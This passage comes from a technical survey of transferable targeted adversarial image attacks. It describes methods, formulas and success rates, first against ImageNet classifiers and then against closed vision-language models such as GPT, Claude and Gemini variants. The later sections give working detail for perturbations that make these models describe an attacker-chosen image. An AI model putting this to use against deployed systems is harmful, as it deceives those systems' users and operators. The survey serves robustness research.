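with λ = 0.8 and η = 0.000001. The table shows results for random target classes out of all 1,000, with a budget of 16. Each cell gives the untargeted and then the targeted success rate in per cent.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 → VGG-19 | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 → VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
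| Momentum on the class score | 45.5 / 2.2 | 48.6 / 1.4 | 44.3 / 2.9 | 46.7 / 1.3 |
| FDA | 64.3 / 18.1 | 64.9 / 15.5 | 56.4 / 12.6 | 54.6 / 6.9 |
| FDA+ms | 91.9 / 23.4 | 91.9 / 21.7 | 87.3 / 15.9 | 85.3 / 10.2 |
| FDA+fd | 81.7 / 30.9 | 81.2 / 29.0 | 82.6 / 24.3 | 78.9 / 15.9 |

FDA+ms causes the most errors, but FDA+fd produces the target label more often. Surprisingly, the extra term in FDA+fd has an effect even though its weight is only one in a million. This is probably because the gradient of the binary cross-entropy shrinks towards zero as the probability g assigns to the target class approaches one. The extra term can then determine the sign of the update and keep the attack from stalling.

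Targeted success peaked when the attack used a middle layer, and the best layer was the same for every victim, so an attacker can look for it using a second network of their own. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues suggest that earlier layers don't yet represent the class concept, while later ones process it in ways specific to one network. Success also depended heavily on the surrogate. In tests with ten target classes, the average targeted success rate was 34% with the best layer of DenseNet-121 and 2.3% with the best layer of VGG-19.

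A follow-up, *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (2020), combined several layers with the output layer and exceeded a 55% success rate in some cases, about 50 percentage points above attacks on the output layer alone. These gains look large partly because the attacks used for comparison were weak, with neither random resizing nor the logit loss. A 300-step attack with both reaches 72.5% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, three times FDA+fd's rate.

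The small classifiers also take a lot of compute to train. Each new target class needs its own classifier, and finding the best layer means training one for every layer tried. If a layer has 100,000 outputs, the first hidden layer of g alone has 20 million weights.

### Training a network to make the perturbation

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, trained one generator per target class. Their method, TTP, needs a surrogate with fixed weights, 50,000 photographs to perturb and 1,300 photographs of the target class. (The paper calls the surrogate a "discriminator", although it doesn't learn anything during the attack.) Each training step works as follows:

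1. Draw a batch of ordinary photographs and a batch of target-class photographs.
2. Make an altered copy of each ordinary photograph by rotating, cropping, flipping or recolouring it.
3. Pass the photographs and their copies through the generator, which returns a new image of the same size for each.
4. Smooth the new images and clip them to the budget.
5. Feed them to the surrogate together with the target-class photographs, compare the outputs, and update the generator's weights.

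Step 4 enforces the budget exactly. With G for the generator and W for a fixed 3×3 smoothing kernel,

x' = clip( min( x + ε, max( W * G(x), x − ε ) ) )

where the outer clip keeps pixel values valid. If a pixel has the value 100 and ε is 16, the result must lie between 84 and 116. A smoothed output of 90 stays as it is, and one of 180 becomes 116. The smoothing comes before the limit, so it can't push a pixel back outside the budget.

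Step 5 uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ. Let p be the softmax of the surrogate's output for a perturbed image, and q the softmax for a target-class photograph. Because the KL divergence changes when p and q swap places, Naseer and colleagues add both versions:

L = Σ_j p_j log(p_j / q_j) + Σ_j q_j log(q_j / p_j)

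They average this over the batch, pairing each perturbed image with a random target photograph. A second term, L_aug, does the same for the altered copies, so that the target's features have to persist when the image is altered.

Naseer and colleagues say that this removes the dependence on class boundaries, but with an ordinary ImageNet surrogate the outputs being compared are the 1,000 class logits. If the surrogate assigns almost all the probability for a target photograph to t, the second sum is close to −log p_t, the usual cross-entropy. The loss also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Suppose photographs of a fire truck typically get 90% for "fire truck", 8% for "tow truck" and 2% for everything else. A perturbed image that gets 90% for "fire truck", 2% for "tow truck" and 8% for everything else has the same cross-entropy on "fire truck" as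 one that matches exactly, but its L is 0.17 instead of zero. The generator therefore has to reproduce the surrogate's usual output for the target class, including the probabilities for similar classes.

The method works without class scores. Naseer and colleagues also trained generators with a surrogate that had learned from unlabelled photographs and had no class outputs. These generators achieved higher targeted transfer than earlier ones that relied on a labelled classifier.

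**The neighbourhood term.** Matching images one pair at a time ignores how the images in a batch relate to each other. Naseer and colleagues therefore build two tables of cosine similarities, using the surrogate's outputs. The first compares every perturbed photograph i with every perturbed altered copy j, and the second compares the target-class photographs with each other:

S^s_ij = cos( D(x'_i), D(x̃'_j) )

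S^t_ij = cos( D(x_t,i), D(x_t,j) )

Here D is the surrogate's output and x̃' is a perturbed copy. A softmax turns each row into probabilities, and the same two-way KL divergence compares the tables to give the third term, L_sim. The generator minimises L + L_aug + L_sim. Photographs of one class resemble each other to varying degrees, and L_sim trains the generator to reproduce that pattern among the perturbed images. In the second table, each photograph has a similarity of 1 with itself. The corresponding entries in the first table compare a perturbed photograph with its own altered copy, so minimising L_sim also brings the surrogate's outputs for the two closer together.

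Naseer and colleagues tested the parts of their method by transferring attacks from ResNet-50 to a VGG-16 trained on stylised images, which is harder to fool than an ordinary VGG-16. With the first term alone, the attacks succeeded more than twice as often as those from earlier generators. Adding the altered copies gave another large gain, and adding the neighbourhood term gave a further improvement.

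TTP's main test used ten target classes and, for each one, perturbed every ImageNet validation photograph from the other classes. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16, TTP reached the target class 81.6% of the time on DenseNet-121 and 78.2% on VGG-19. With 100 target classes, these rates fell to 77.5% and 69.6%, so the original ten were easier than average. Generators trained to perturb paintings did about as well on photographs as those trained on photographs, which suggests that generators learn more about the target class than about the images they alter.

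### One generator for many classes

TTP needs 1,000 generators to cover all of ImageNet, one for each class. *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) instead gives the generator the target class as a second input. A small network turns the class into a vector, which the generator attaches to every position of its internal feature map. Each training step draws a random target class for each photograph and minimises the ordinary cross-entropy for that class.

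They enforce the budget with a smooth function instead of clipping:

δ = ε tanh(G(x, t))

The perturbation δ approaches ε but never exceeds it. Under TTP's rule, a pixel that has reached the limit contributes no gradient, because a small change in the generator's output no longer changes the image. With tanh, the gradient shrinks gradually as the pixel approaches the limit.

A single generator for several target classes reached an average success rate of 51.1% on six victim models. It becomes less effective as the number of classes grows, so Yang and colleagues divide the 1,000 classes among 10 to 20 generators, with 50 to 100 classes each. They group dissimilar classes together because similar ones interfere with each other during training, and they measure similarity using each class's weights in the surrogate's last layer. This division lets an attacker target any of the 1,000 classes,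 but the average success rate falls to 29.1%.

Yang and colleagues also stretched the perturbations from the range −16 to 16 to the full range of pixel values and fed them to classifiers without a photograph. Even classifiers that had not been used in the training recognised the target class with high confidence. A perturbation within a budget of 16 can evidently contain a pattern that several networks recognise as the target class, at least when its contrast is increased eightfold.

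### A second discriminator and a blurred photograph

*Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combines the ideas behind FDA and TTP. The generator minimises TTP's two-way KL divergence on the surrogate's outputs, but it must also fool a second network, which looks at features from a middle layer. This feature discriminator learns to tell the features of real target photographs from those of perturbed images:

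discriminator: minimise −log D(r_t) − log(1 − D(r'))

generator: minimise L − log D(r')

Here r_t and r' are the two sets of features, and D is the discriminator's estimate of how likely they are to come from the target class. (The paper's expanded formula for the first loss swaps the two cases, but its algorithm gives them correctly.) FDA's small classifier stays fixed during the attack, so a perturbation can exploit its particular mistakes. This method's discriminator keeps learning from the generator's latest images and can correct such mistakes. During training, the method also deletes random squares of the perturbation so that the pattern can't depend on one part of the image.

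On ordinary photographs, the method by Wang, Yang and colleagues had a targeted success rate of 90.5% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, compared with 78.6% for TTP, and 95.1% from VGG-19 to DenseNet-121, compared with 41.2% for TTP. The second result is questionable because VGG networks are usually much worse surrogates than ResNets, and because when they repeated the test with paintings, their method reached 39.1% and TTP 42.5%. The averages also cover only three target classes, two of them birds.

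The low-frequency generator in *LFAA* (Wang, Shi and Wang, 2023) is based on a different observation, that fine texture strongly influences classifiers. Most of this texture is in an image's high-frequency component, which remains when a blurred version of the image is subtracted. Wang, Shi and Wang replaced this component in 1,000 photographs with the one from a picture of a bull mastiff. Five networks misclassified 21% to 42% of the resulting images, but labelled at most 6.1% as "bull mastiff".

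They then trained a generator to supply the missing information, using Yang and colleagues' design for several target classes. It adds its output to a blurred copy of the photograph and clips the sum to the budget around the original:

x' = clip_{x,ε}( G(x, t) + W * x )

W is now a 17×17 kernel, and the loss is the cross-entropy on t. Despite the method's name, the perturbation contains much fine texture, because it has to replace the detail that the blur removes. The formula gives the generator a starting point where the original texture is already weaker. It doesn't make any new images possible, since an ordinary generator could learn to subtract the same detail.

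With four target classes, *LFAA*'s generator reached a success rate of 80.1% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, compared with 55.2% for Yang and colleagues' generator. With 100 classes divided between two generators, the corresponding rates from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 were 39.8% and 18.0%. *LFAA* also reports only 9.8% for the logit attack from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, probably because its version of the attack left out random resizing. The paper's large lead over that attack therefore isn't a fair measure of what generators add.

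### Training against surrogates that disagree

In the toy example with a linear surrogate and victim, the attack missed the shared target region because the surrogate alone didn't show that the third input was unreliable. A second surrogate that disagreed about this input would have shown it. *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (Zhao, Chu and colleagues, 2023) introduces M3D, a method that trains surrogates to disagree in this way and is based on a bound for the error on an unseen victim.

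Let H be a set of classifiers that all do well on the task, and assume that it includes both the surrogate h_s and the victim h_b. Let f_t be an imaginary classifier that gives every image the label t. For adversarial examples drawn from a distribution Q, the attack's error on the victim is the average difference between h_b and f_t. The bound is

E_Q(h_b, f_t) ≤ Ê_Z(h_s, f_t) + sup_{h,h'∈H} Ê_Z(h, h') + Ω

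The hats mark averages over a finite sample Z of adversarial examples, "sup" is the largest disagreement between any two classifiers in H, and Ω accounts for the gap between the sample and the full distribution. The attacker can choose the probability with which the bound holds, and a higher probability requires a larger Ω.

To prove this, suppose the difference between two classifiers is the share of images they label differently. If the victim doesn't output t on an image, either the surrogate doesn't output t or the two disagree. The victim's error is therefore at most the surrogate's error plus their disagreement. The attacker can't measure that disagreement, but it can't exceed the largest disagreement between any two classifiers in H. If the surrogate misses the target on 2% of images and no two classifiers in H disagree on more than 10%, the victim misses it on at most 12%, apart from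 Ω.

Most attacks reduce only the first term. M3D tries to reduce the second as well, using a generator G and two surrogates, D_1 and D_2, of the same design. The training alternates between two updates:

- The generator minimises the cross-entropy on t for both surrogates, plus the L1 distance between their outputs on the perturbed images.
- The surrogates minimise the cross-entropy on the true labels of unaltered photographs, minus the same L1 distance.

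The surrogates therefore have to classify ordinary photographs well while disagreeing as much as possible about perturbed ones. The generator then has to find perturbations that keep this disagreement small. The table compares the targeted success rates (%) of M3D and TTP on the test that Naseer and colleagues introduced, with a perturbation budget of 16.

| Surrogate → victim | TTP | M3D |
|---|---|---|
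| VGG-19 → DenseNet-121 | 45.8 | 79.5 |
| VGG-19 → ResNet-152 | 27.2 | 68.4 |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-19 | 58.9 | 92.7 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 68.7 | 94.2 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-19 | 78.2 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 81.6 | 94.4 |

M3D improves most where TTP was weakest, and it makes VGG-19 a useful surrogate. The disagreement term accounts for most of the gain. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and VGG-19 as the victim, a generator trained against one fixed surrogate reached 71.3%. Using two trainable surrogates without the disagreement term raised this to 76.9%, and adding the term raised it to 92.4%.

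The same experiment casts some doubt on how much TTP's loss contributes. The generator with one fixed surrogate, apparently using only cross-entropy, reached 81.7% on DenseNet-121, practically the same as TTP. It was also within about two points of TTP on two larger ResNets. TTP did better on VGG-19 and on a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, where the rates were 30.2% and 24.2%. Matching the target's whole output may therefore matter mainly for victims that differ a lot from the surrogate.

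### What the bound does not guarantee

M3D's high success rates are experimental results, and the bound doesn't imply them. The bound assumes that the victim belongs to H, but a network's performance on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to how it responds to perturbed ones. If H includes a network that resists the attack, the largest disagreement is close to 100% and the bound is not useful.

Zhao, Chu and colleagues' own results include such a network. M3D's perturbations produced the target class 98.3% of the time on an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.85% of the time on an adversarially trained one. If both belong to H, the disagreement term is at least 97.5%. Adding the surrogate's 1.7% error gives a bound that allows the attack to fail on more than 99% of images, which is what happened. Excluding adversarially trained networks from H would tighten the bound, but it would then no longer cover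 a victim that might be adversarially trained.

The attacker also can't compute the largest disagreement between any two networks in H. M3D estimates it from two surrogates of the same design, D_1 and D_2, so the estimate is too low unless training finds the pair that disagrees most. Even if D_1 and D_2 disagree little at the end of training, a network of another design may not agree with them.

The proof also needs a measure of difference that obeys the triangle inequality, such as the share of differing labels, but the generator's attack loss is cross-entropy, which doesn't obey it. Zhao, Chu and colleagues describe Ω as minor and leave it out of the training. Ω doesn't affect which perturbation is best for a given sample, but terms of this kind usually grow with the variety of classifiers in H, and for deep networks they can be too large for a bound to be informative.

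The method could also work for a reason unrelated to the bound. D_1 and D_2 can disagree about an image that the generator is pushing towards t only if at least one of them resists the perturbation. Training may therefore make the surrogates slightly robust, which would by itself help targeted transfer, as it did in Springer and colleagues' experiments.

### Generators compared with the logit attack

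A generator does most of its computation during training, before the attack. TTP trains for 20 passes over 50,000 photographs and an altered copy of each, so it processes two million perturbed images per target class. A 300-step attack computes two million gradients over about 6,700 photographs. This comparison understates the generator's computation because it leaves out running the generator itself during training.

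| Method | Trained for each target class | Images needed besides the one attacked | Work per attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Attack | Nothing | A photograph of the target class | 10 gradient steps |
| FDA | One small classifier per layer tried | Labelled training photographs | An iterative search |
| TTP | One generator | 1,300 of the target class and 50,000 others | One generator pass |
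| Yang and colleagues | A share of one generator | Unlabelled photographs | One generator pass |
| M3D | One generator and two surrogates | About 50,000 labelled photographs | One generator pass |
| Logit attack | Nothing | None | 300 gradient steps |

Zhao, Liu and Larson compared TTP and the logit attack on ten target classes. With a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DenseNet-121 as the victim and a budget of 16, TTP reached the target class 79.6% of the time and the logit attack 75.9%. With a budget of 8, TTP's rate fell to 37.5% and the logit attack's to 44.5%. When both methods used an ensemble of surrogates, the logit attack had the higher success rate at both budgets.

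A generator's perturbations for one target class probably resemble each other, since the same weights produce them all, and they need enough contrast for their shared pattern to dominate any photograph. The logit attack searches separately for each photograph, so it can adapt to its content. This could explain why halving the budget lowered TTP's success rate by 42 percentage points and the logit attack's by 31, although the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

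M3D came later, and Zhao, Chu and colleagues don't compare it with the logit attack. M3D's success rates of 92% to 94% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate are far above the logit attack's 75.9%, but iterative attacks have also improved. S4ST reached 89.2% on seven convolutional victims with one ResNet-50, the best combination in *Everywhere Attack* (2025) reached 69.8% on four victims, and L2T reached 77.6% on seven in the 2026 benchmark. These iterative attacks were tested on many target classes. TTP's success rate fell by four to nine points when its test grew from ten target classes to 100, so M3D's lead of a few points over S4ST could come from the choice of classes.

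Tests on Google Cloud Vision also leave the ranking of these methods unclear. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, M3D made the service return the target or a similar label for 61% of the images aimed at "bulldog" and 37% of those aimed at "goose", compared with 25% and 4% for TTP. S4ST with one surrogate reached 56% and 63% by a similarly loose standard, but the service may have changed between the two tests.

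## Targeted transfer against vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written prompt and answers in words. Because it has no fixed list of labels, the attacker chooses a target image instead of a target class, and tries to make the victim model describe a perturbed photograph as if it showed the target image. If the photograph shows a butterfly and the target image shows a man asleep among cats, the attack succeeds when the victim describes a man in bed with cats. The attack uses the same perturbation budget and small gradient steps as attacks on classifiers, but a different loss and a different test for success.

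### Success according to a judge

In the usual test, the victim model describes both the perturbed photograph and the target image, and a second language model judges the similarity of the two descriptions on a scale from 0 to 1. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, use GPT-4o as the judge and count a score of at least 0.5 as a success. (MLLM stands for multimodal large language model, a common name for these systems.) Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, give their judge the same instructions but require a score above 0.5. In those instructions, 0.5 is both the highest score for descriptions that share only a general theme and the lowest for descriptions of the same subject. The two rules could therefore give different success rates if the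 judge often returns exactly 0.5.

Because the victim model generates both descriptions, an error in its description of the target image doesn't count against the attack if the same error appears in its description of the adversarial image. Chance matches seem to be rare, since the weakest attack that Jia and colleagues tested succeeded on 0.1% of pairs across six commercial models, with a mean similarity of 0.015.

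### From the target logit to an embedding

A classifier's last layer computes the target logit from the image's features F(x) and a list of weights w_t for the target class:

z_t = w_t · F(x) + b_t

CLIP, a family of open models trained to match photographs with captions, has no such list for each class. Its image encoder turns an image into an embedding E(x), a list of numbers that points in a similar direction to the embedding of a fitting caption. The attacker computes the embedding of the target image x_t and uses it in place of the class weights. The quantity to raise is the cosine similarity

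cos( E(x'), E(x_t) ) = E(x') · E(x_t) / ( ‖E(x')‖_2 ‖E(x_t)‖_2 )

With several encoders, the attacker maximises a weighted sum of these similarities within the usual L∞ budget. Because the cosine ignores the length of the embeddings, this objective is closest to the loss in *Logit Margin Matters* that minimises the angle between an image's features and the target class's weights. Like the logit loss, it has no term for competitors, so it doesn't directly suppress the photograph's original content. Even before any attack, the randomly paired photographs in Jia and colleagues' test had an average CLIP similarity of about 0.47.

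Pretrained image encoders make useful surrogates because many vision-language models contain one. In a typical open model, the encoder, often CLIP's, processes the image, and a small adapter converts its output into a form the language model can use. The language model receives nothing else about the image, so if the perturbed photograph produces nearly the same encoder output as the target image, the language model should describe the target image. The attacker can therefore compute gradients through the encoder alone.

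Against closed models, the attack depends on the victim's encoder having learned features similar to CLIP's, which attackers can't check directly because developers don't publish the encoders. Springer and colleagues found that attacks on an ordinary ImageNet classifier almost never transferred to CLIP, which suggests that the surrogate and victim should have similar training objectives.

### From whole images to crops and patches

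*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attack of this kind. It perturbs an image so that its embedding moves towards that of a target image or text.

Two later attacks that also compare whole images rarely succeed against current commercial models. Chain of Attack (COA) repeatedly updates the perturbation using both images and text, and AnyAttack trains a generator on a large collection of unlabelled images. When Jia and colleagues gave both attacks the same five surrogates as their own method and tested them on six commercial models, COA succeeded for 0.1% of image pairs and AnyAttack for 0.6%.

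M-Attack, presented at NeurIPS 2025, succeeded for 34.8% in the same test. At each step it takes one random crop of the perturbed photograph and another of the target image, and maximises

cos( E(crop_1(x')), E(crop_2(x_t)) )

This averages the gradient over views, as cropping does in attacks on classifiers, but the target varies too. Many regions of the photograph have to resemble parts of the target image, so the perturbation can't rely on a single pattern over the whole picture. M-Attack had a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, according to the paper's subtitle. Jia and colleagues measured 28.5% on GPT-5.5 and 21.9% on GPT-5.4. The newer models may be harder to attack, but differences in the images and the criterion for success could also explain part of the drop. A second version, M-Attack-v2, uses several crops at each step and averaged 53.7% on the six commercial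 models.

Feature optimal alignment (FOA), also from NeurIPS 2025, adds a comparison of smaller regions. The encoders divide an image into square patches and produce a list of features for each patch, plus one list that summarises the whole image. M-Attack compares only the summaries. FOA also groups each image's patches into K clusters with similar features and matches the clusters of the two images by optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move quantities from one set of places to another. If S_ij is the cosine similarity between cluster i of the perturbed image and cluster j of the target image, it finds weights P_ij that

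minimise Σ_ij P_ij (1 − S_ij)

with P_ij ≥ 0 and every row and column of P adding up to 1/K. The attack then raises the similarities of the matched clusters in proportion to these weights.

The fixed row and column totals can force poor matches. Suppose each image has two clusters. The perturbed image's first cluster has similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 to the target's first and second clusters, and its second cluster has similarities of 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing first with first and second with second gives a total of 1.0, while the opposite pairing gives 0.5. The method uses the first pairing, so half the weight goes to a pair with a similarity of only 0.1, which may be two unrelated pieces of background. FOA averaged 39.7% on the six commercial models, five percentage points more than M-Attack.

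### One perturbation for any photograph

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for each photograph. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, looked for one perturbation per target image that works on any photograph. The attacker has a small set of source photographs x_1 to x_n, usually fewer than 20, and solves

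minimise (1/n) Σ_j Σ_s loss_s( x_j + δ, x_t ) subject to max_i |δ_i| ≤ 16/255

The test then uses photographs from outside the set. A perturbation made for one photograph may rely on that photograph's details. In one example, an FOA perturbation aimed at "cat" relied on local shadows in its source image and failed on a different image.

Simply running a crop-based attack on many photographs is unstable, because each step draws a random photograph, a random crop of it and a random crop of the target. Lu and colleagues average over m crops of the target at each step, which divides the gradient variance due to those crops by m if they are independent. However, one of the m crops is fixed on the region where a surrogate's attention is strongest. This fixed crop steadies the search but also shifts the objective towards that region, so their proof that the average is unbiased doesn't strictly apply.

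The attack also gives more weight to the parts of each photograph that already resemble the target, since one perturbation can't align every part of every image. The search starts from a perturbation learned across many targets, and 50 steps from there do about as well as 300 steps from zero, and sometimes better. On unseen photographs, the attack beat the strongest universal attack in the comparison by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 on Gemini 2.0.

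### Coarser targets and other layers

Wang, Ma and colleagues (May 2026) present PRAF-Attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*. It changes both the target image and the layers that the attack uses. They argue that matching fine detail from the first step traps the search in features specific to the surrogates. They therefore shrink the target image to 56 pixels square and enlarge it again, which leaves only its coarse layout. They move to 112 pixels after a third of the process and finish at the full 224.

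PRAF-Attack chooses intermediate layers by comparing two gradients on the unperturbed photograph. One comes from the summary features of all the surrogates, and the other from the average patch features at a single layer. A high cosine similarity means that the layer would change the image in nearly the same direction as the whole ensemble. The attack ranks the layers by this similarity and uses those ranked first, third and fifth, because neighbouring layers tend to carry the same information. It repeats the selection at each resolution, but both gradients always use the unperturbed photograph and the full-resolution target, so the result should be the same each time apart from the effects of random cropping.

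At the chosen layers, the attack compares patches in the same position in both images and keeps only the most similar 60%. This takes much less computation than optimal transport, but it can't match an object on the left of one image with an object on the right of the other. The paper reports that the attack transfers better than seven earlier ones to six open and six commercial models.

In September 2026, Nie and colleagues made a broader case against relying on the final layer alone. They compared layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two layers arrange the same set of inputs in a similar way. If X and Y hold the two layers' features, with one row per input and each column shifted to have a mean of zero, then

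CKA = ‖YᵀX‖_F² / ( ‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F )

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value is 1 if the two arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall scale. On 1,000 pairs of photographs and captions, CLIP's image and text features matched across several late layers. Some pairs of earlier layers matched as well as the final pair or better. The same was true between CLIP and the encoders of two open vision-language models, LLaVA and InternVL.

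Their O-Attack therefore uses up to 15 late layers of each image encoder. It also applies dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the surrogates, so that the perturbation can't depend on one exact set of features. For each surrogate and each of ten crops, it computes an image score, which is the similarity to the target image, and a text score, which is the similarity to a caption of the target minus the similarity to a caption of the original photograph. The text score brings back the competitor that the basic objective leaves out. The loss is

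−μ_v + λ_v σ_v² + α ( −μ_t + λ_t σ_t² )

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the scores, v marks the image scores and t the text scores. Two surrogates with image scores of 0.8 and 0.2 have the same mean as two with scores of 0.5, but the variance term penalises the first pair, so the attack can't make up for a resistant surrogate by fooling an easy one even more.

One experiment tested O-Attack with parts removed. Averaged over six commercial models, M-Attack succeeded 39.7% of the time. O-Attack succeeded 59.8% of the time without captions, additional layers or dropout, 60.7% with captions, 71.2% with captions and additional layers, and 81.4% with all three. The additional layers therefore added about ten points, which supports the diagnosis. But O-Attack was already 20 points ahead of M-Attack without any of the three, so using a single layer can explain only part of M-Attack's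 weakness. The intermediate versions' results on each model are all whole percentages, which suggests tests on 100 pairs, while the figures for M-Attack and the full O-Attack come from the main test on 1,000.

### The October 2026 attack

Jia and colleagues return to FOA and change two things. They call the result IAU-FOA.

The first change loosens the optimal transport. A cluster no longer has to carry exactly 1/K of the weight, and the penalty for departing from that share depends on how well the cluster matches anything in the target image. If r_i is cluster i's best similarity to any target cluster, its penalty has the strength

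ρ_i = 0.2 r_i / mean(r)

In the example with two clusters, r is 0.9 and 0.3, so the penalties are 0.3 and 0.1. Solving the problem with the paper's settings reduces the poorly matched pair's share of the weight from 46% under fixed totals to about 10%. (The share under fixed totals is slightly below half because the solver smooths the weights.)

IAU-FOA also feeds the surrogates five copies of the perturbed photograph at each step. It multiplies their brightness by 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and scales the red, green and blue channels by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5. This again averages gradients, but over changes in lighting instead of size or position.

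Like FOA, the attack adjusts how much weight it gives each surrogate as it runs. A surrogate gets slightly more weight if its similarity score has just risen. For example, if one of five surrogates improves by 10% while the others stay the same, its weight rises to about 8% above an equal share.

In tests on 100 image pairs, the full attack averaged 85.5% on six commercial models. The average fell to 67.5% without the brightness and colour changes and to 69.2% without the patch matching. Using fixed totals in the optimal transport gave 81.2%, and using equal weights gave 80.0%. An older way of making five copies, which mixes in other photographs, reached 81.8%, so most of the benefit comes from having varied copies of some kind.

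The paper also proves that matching clusters by optimal transport can help more on the victim model than matching them all equally. The proof covers the version with fixed totals, but the attack uses a looser one. The proof also assumes that raising the similarity of corresponding clusters on the surrogate helps on the victim, which is close to assuming transfer. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't establish this for any closed model.

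The main test used 1,000 photographs from the NIPS 2017 set, each paired with a random image from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The budget was 16 on the 0–255 scale, and each attack ran for 300 steps. The surrogates were three CLIP encoders, DINOv2 (trained on images without captions), and InternVL3-1B (a small open vision-language model). The prompt was a request for a description of at most 25 words.

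In August 2026 they ran this test on five recent commercial models. For comparison they used M-Attack-v2 and MPCAttack, an earlier 2026 attack that combines surrogates trained in different ways. The table gives targeted success rates in per cent.

| Victim | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5 | 25.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6 | 29.9 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3 | 31.5 | 61.4 |
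| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Mean | 41.7 | 45.2 | 66.7 |

IAU-FOA doubles the success rate of earlier attacks on the GPT models but raises it by only seven percentage points on Claude Opus 5, where those attacks already worked two thirds of the time.

On six older commercial models, IAU-FOA's success rate averaged 75.0%. The lower figure for the recent models is probably a better guide to how well the attack would work on an unfamiliar model, because Jia and colleagues chose settings such as the number of clusters by comparing success rates on the six older models, which a strict transfer attacker couldn't do. This tuning can't explain the whole difference, though, because MPCAttack's success rate also fell, from 58.9% on the older models to 45.2% on the recent ones.

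### Two papers, different rates for the same attacks

O-Attack's 77.1% average on ten commercial models doesn't mean it is stronger than IAU-FOA. The two papers share three victims and test six of the same earlier attacks on them. The table leaves out COA and AnyAttack, which never exceeded 2.3% on these victims in either paper. Each cell gives the success rates in per cent at a budget of 16, first from Nie and colleagues, then from Jia and colleagues.

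| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 29.1 / 21.9 | 42.8 / 42.5 | 38.2 / 31.2 |
| FOA | 35.0 / 29.6 | 50.2 / 47.4 | 48.3 / 34.2 |
| M-Attack-v2 | 46.5 / 38.3 | 76.4 / 63.0 | 66.7 / 50.6 |
| MPCAttack | 43.5 / 39.0 | 76.7 / 62.1 | 77.6 / 67.5 |
| Each paper's own attack | 77.2 / 67.2 | 81.6 / 74.4 | 80.9 / 78.9 |

The first figure is higher in every cell, by up to 16 points for the same attack. O-Attack's apparent lead of 2 to 10 points over IAU-FOA is no larger than these differences. The choice of surrogates can't explain all of the differences, because MPCAttack used the same five in both papers. The random target images, the wording of the prompt or updates to the commercial services could also contribute. However, O-Attack needs only three surrogates, and it reached 60.0% on six models with just one.

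The choice of images can change results substantially, even within one paper. Against the same six victim models, IAU-FOA averaged 85.5% on the 100 pairs that Jia and colleagues used for their smaller experiments and 75.0% on all 1,000 pairs.

### Why ImageNet rates are not comparable

The percentages in these tests are not directly comparable with those for ImageNet classifiers, even though most work on those classifiers uses the same NIPS photographs and the same budget. An ImageNet attack succeeds only if the target label ranks first out of 1,000. The judge in these tests is instructed to overlook differences in detail, and it accepts any description that shares the target's main subject.

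A description can also include both the original content and the target, whereas a targeted attack on a classifier succeeds only if the target class outscores the original one. In an example from Nie and colleagues, the photograph shows a motorboat and the target image shows sheep in a field. Several victim models produced descriptions of sheep looking out of a red vehicle, and some included the Yamaha name from the boat. Under the judge's instructions, extra information shouldn't lower the score much unless it contradicts the other description, so an answer like this could count as a success.

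The success rate also depends on the threshold. When Nie and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, success fell steadily across 19 models, and on many of them it was close to zero at the strictest settings. O-Attack stayed ahead of FOA over most of the range, so its lead doesn't depend on the choice of 0.5 as the threshold.

Neither paper reports the untargeted success rate, which is how often the descriptions were wrong in any way. The closest evidence is a test in which six commercial models answered questions about 300 photographs. Their accuracy was 60.7% on the unaltered photographs, 29.3% after M-Attack and 16.1% after O-Attack. Like an untargeted success rate, accuracy reflects any kind of error, but a model can also guess some answers correctly without recognising the image, so these figures can't be used to calculate the gap between targeted and untargeted success.

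The choice of target seems to matter less than on ImageNet, where the least likely classes were much harder to reach than the second-ranked one. In IAU-FOA attacks on six commercial models, the original and target images had an average CLIP similarity of 0.475 when the attack succeeded and 0.466 when it failed. This is a weak test, because random pairs of photographs may all be about equally unrelated.

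### Where the attacks fail

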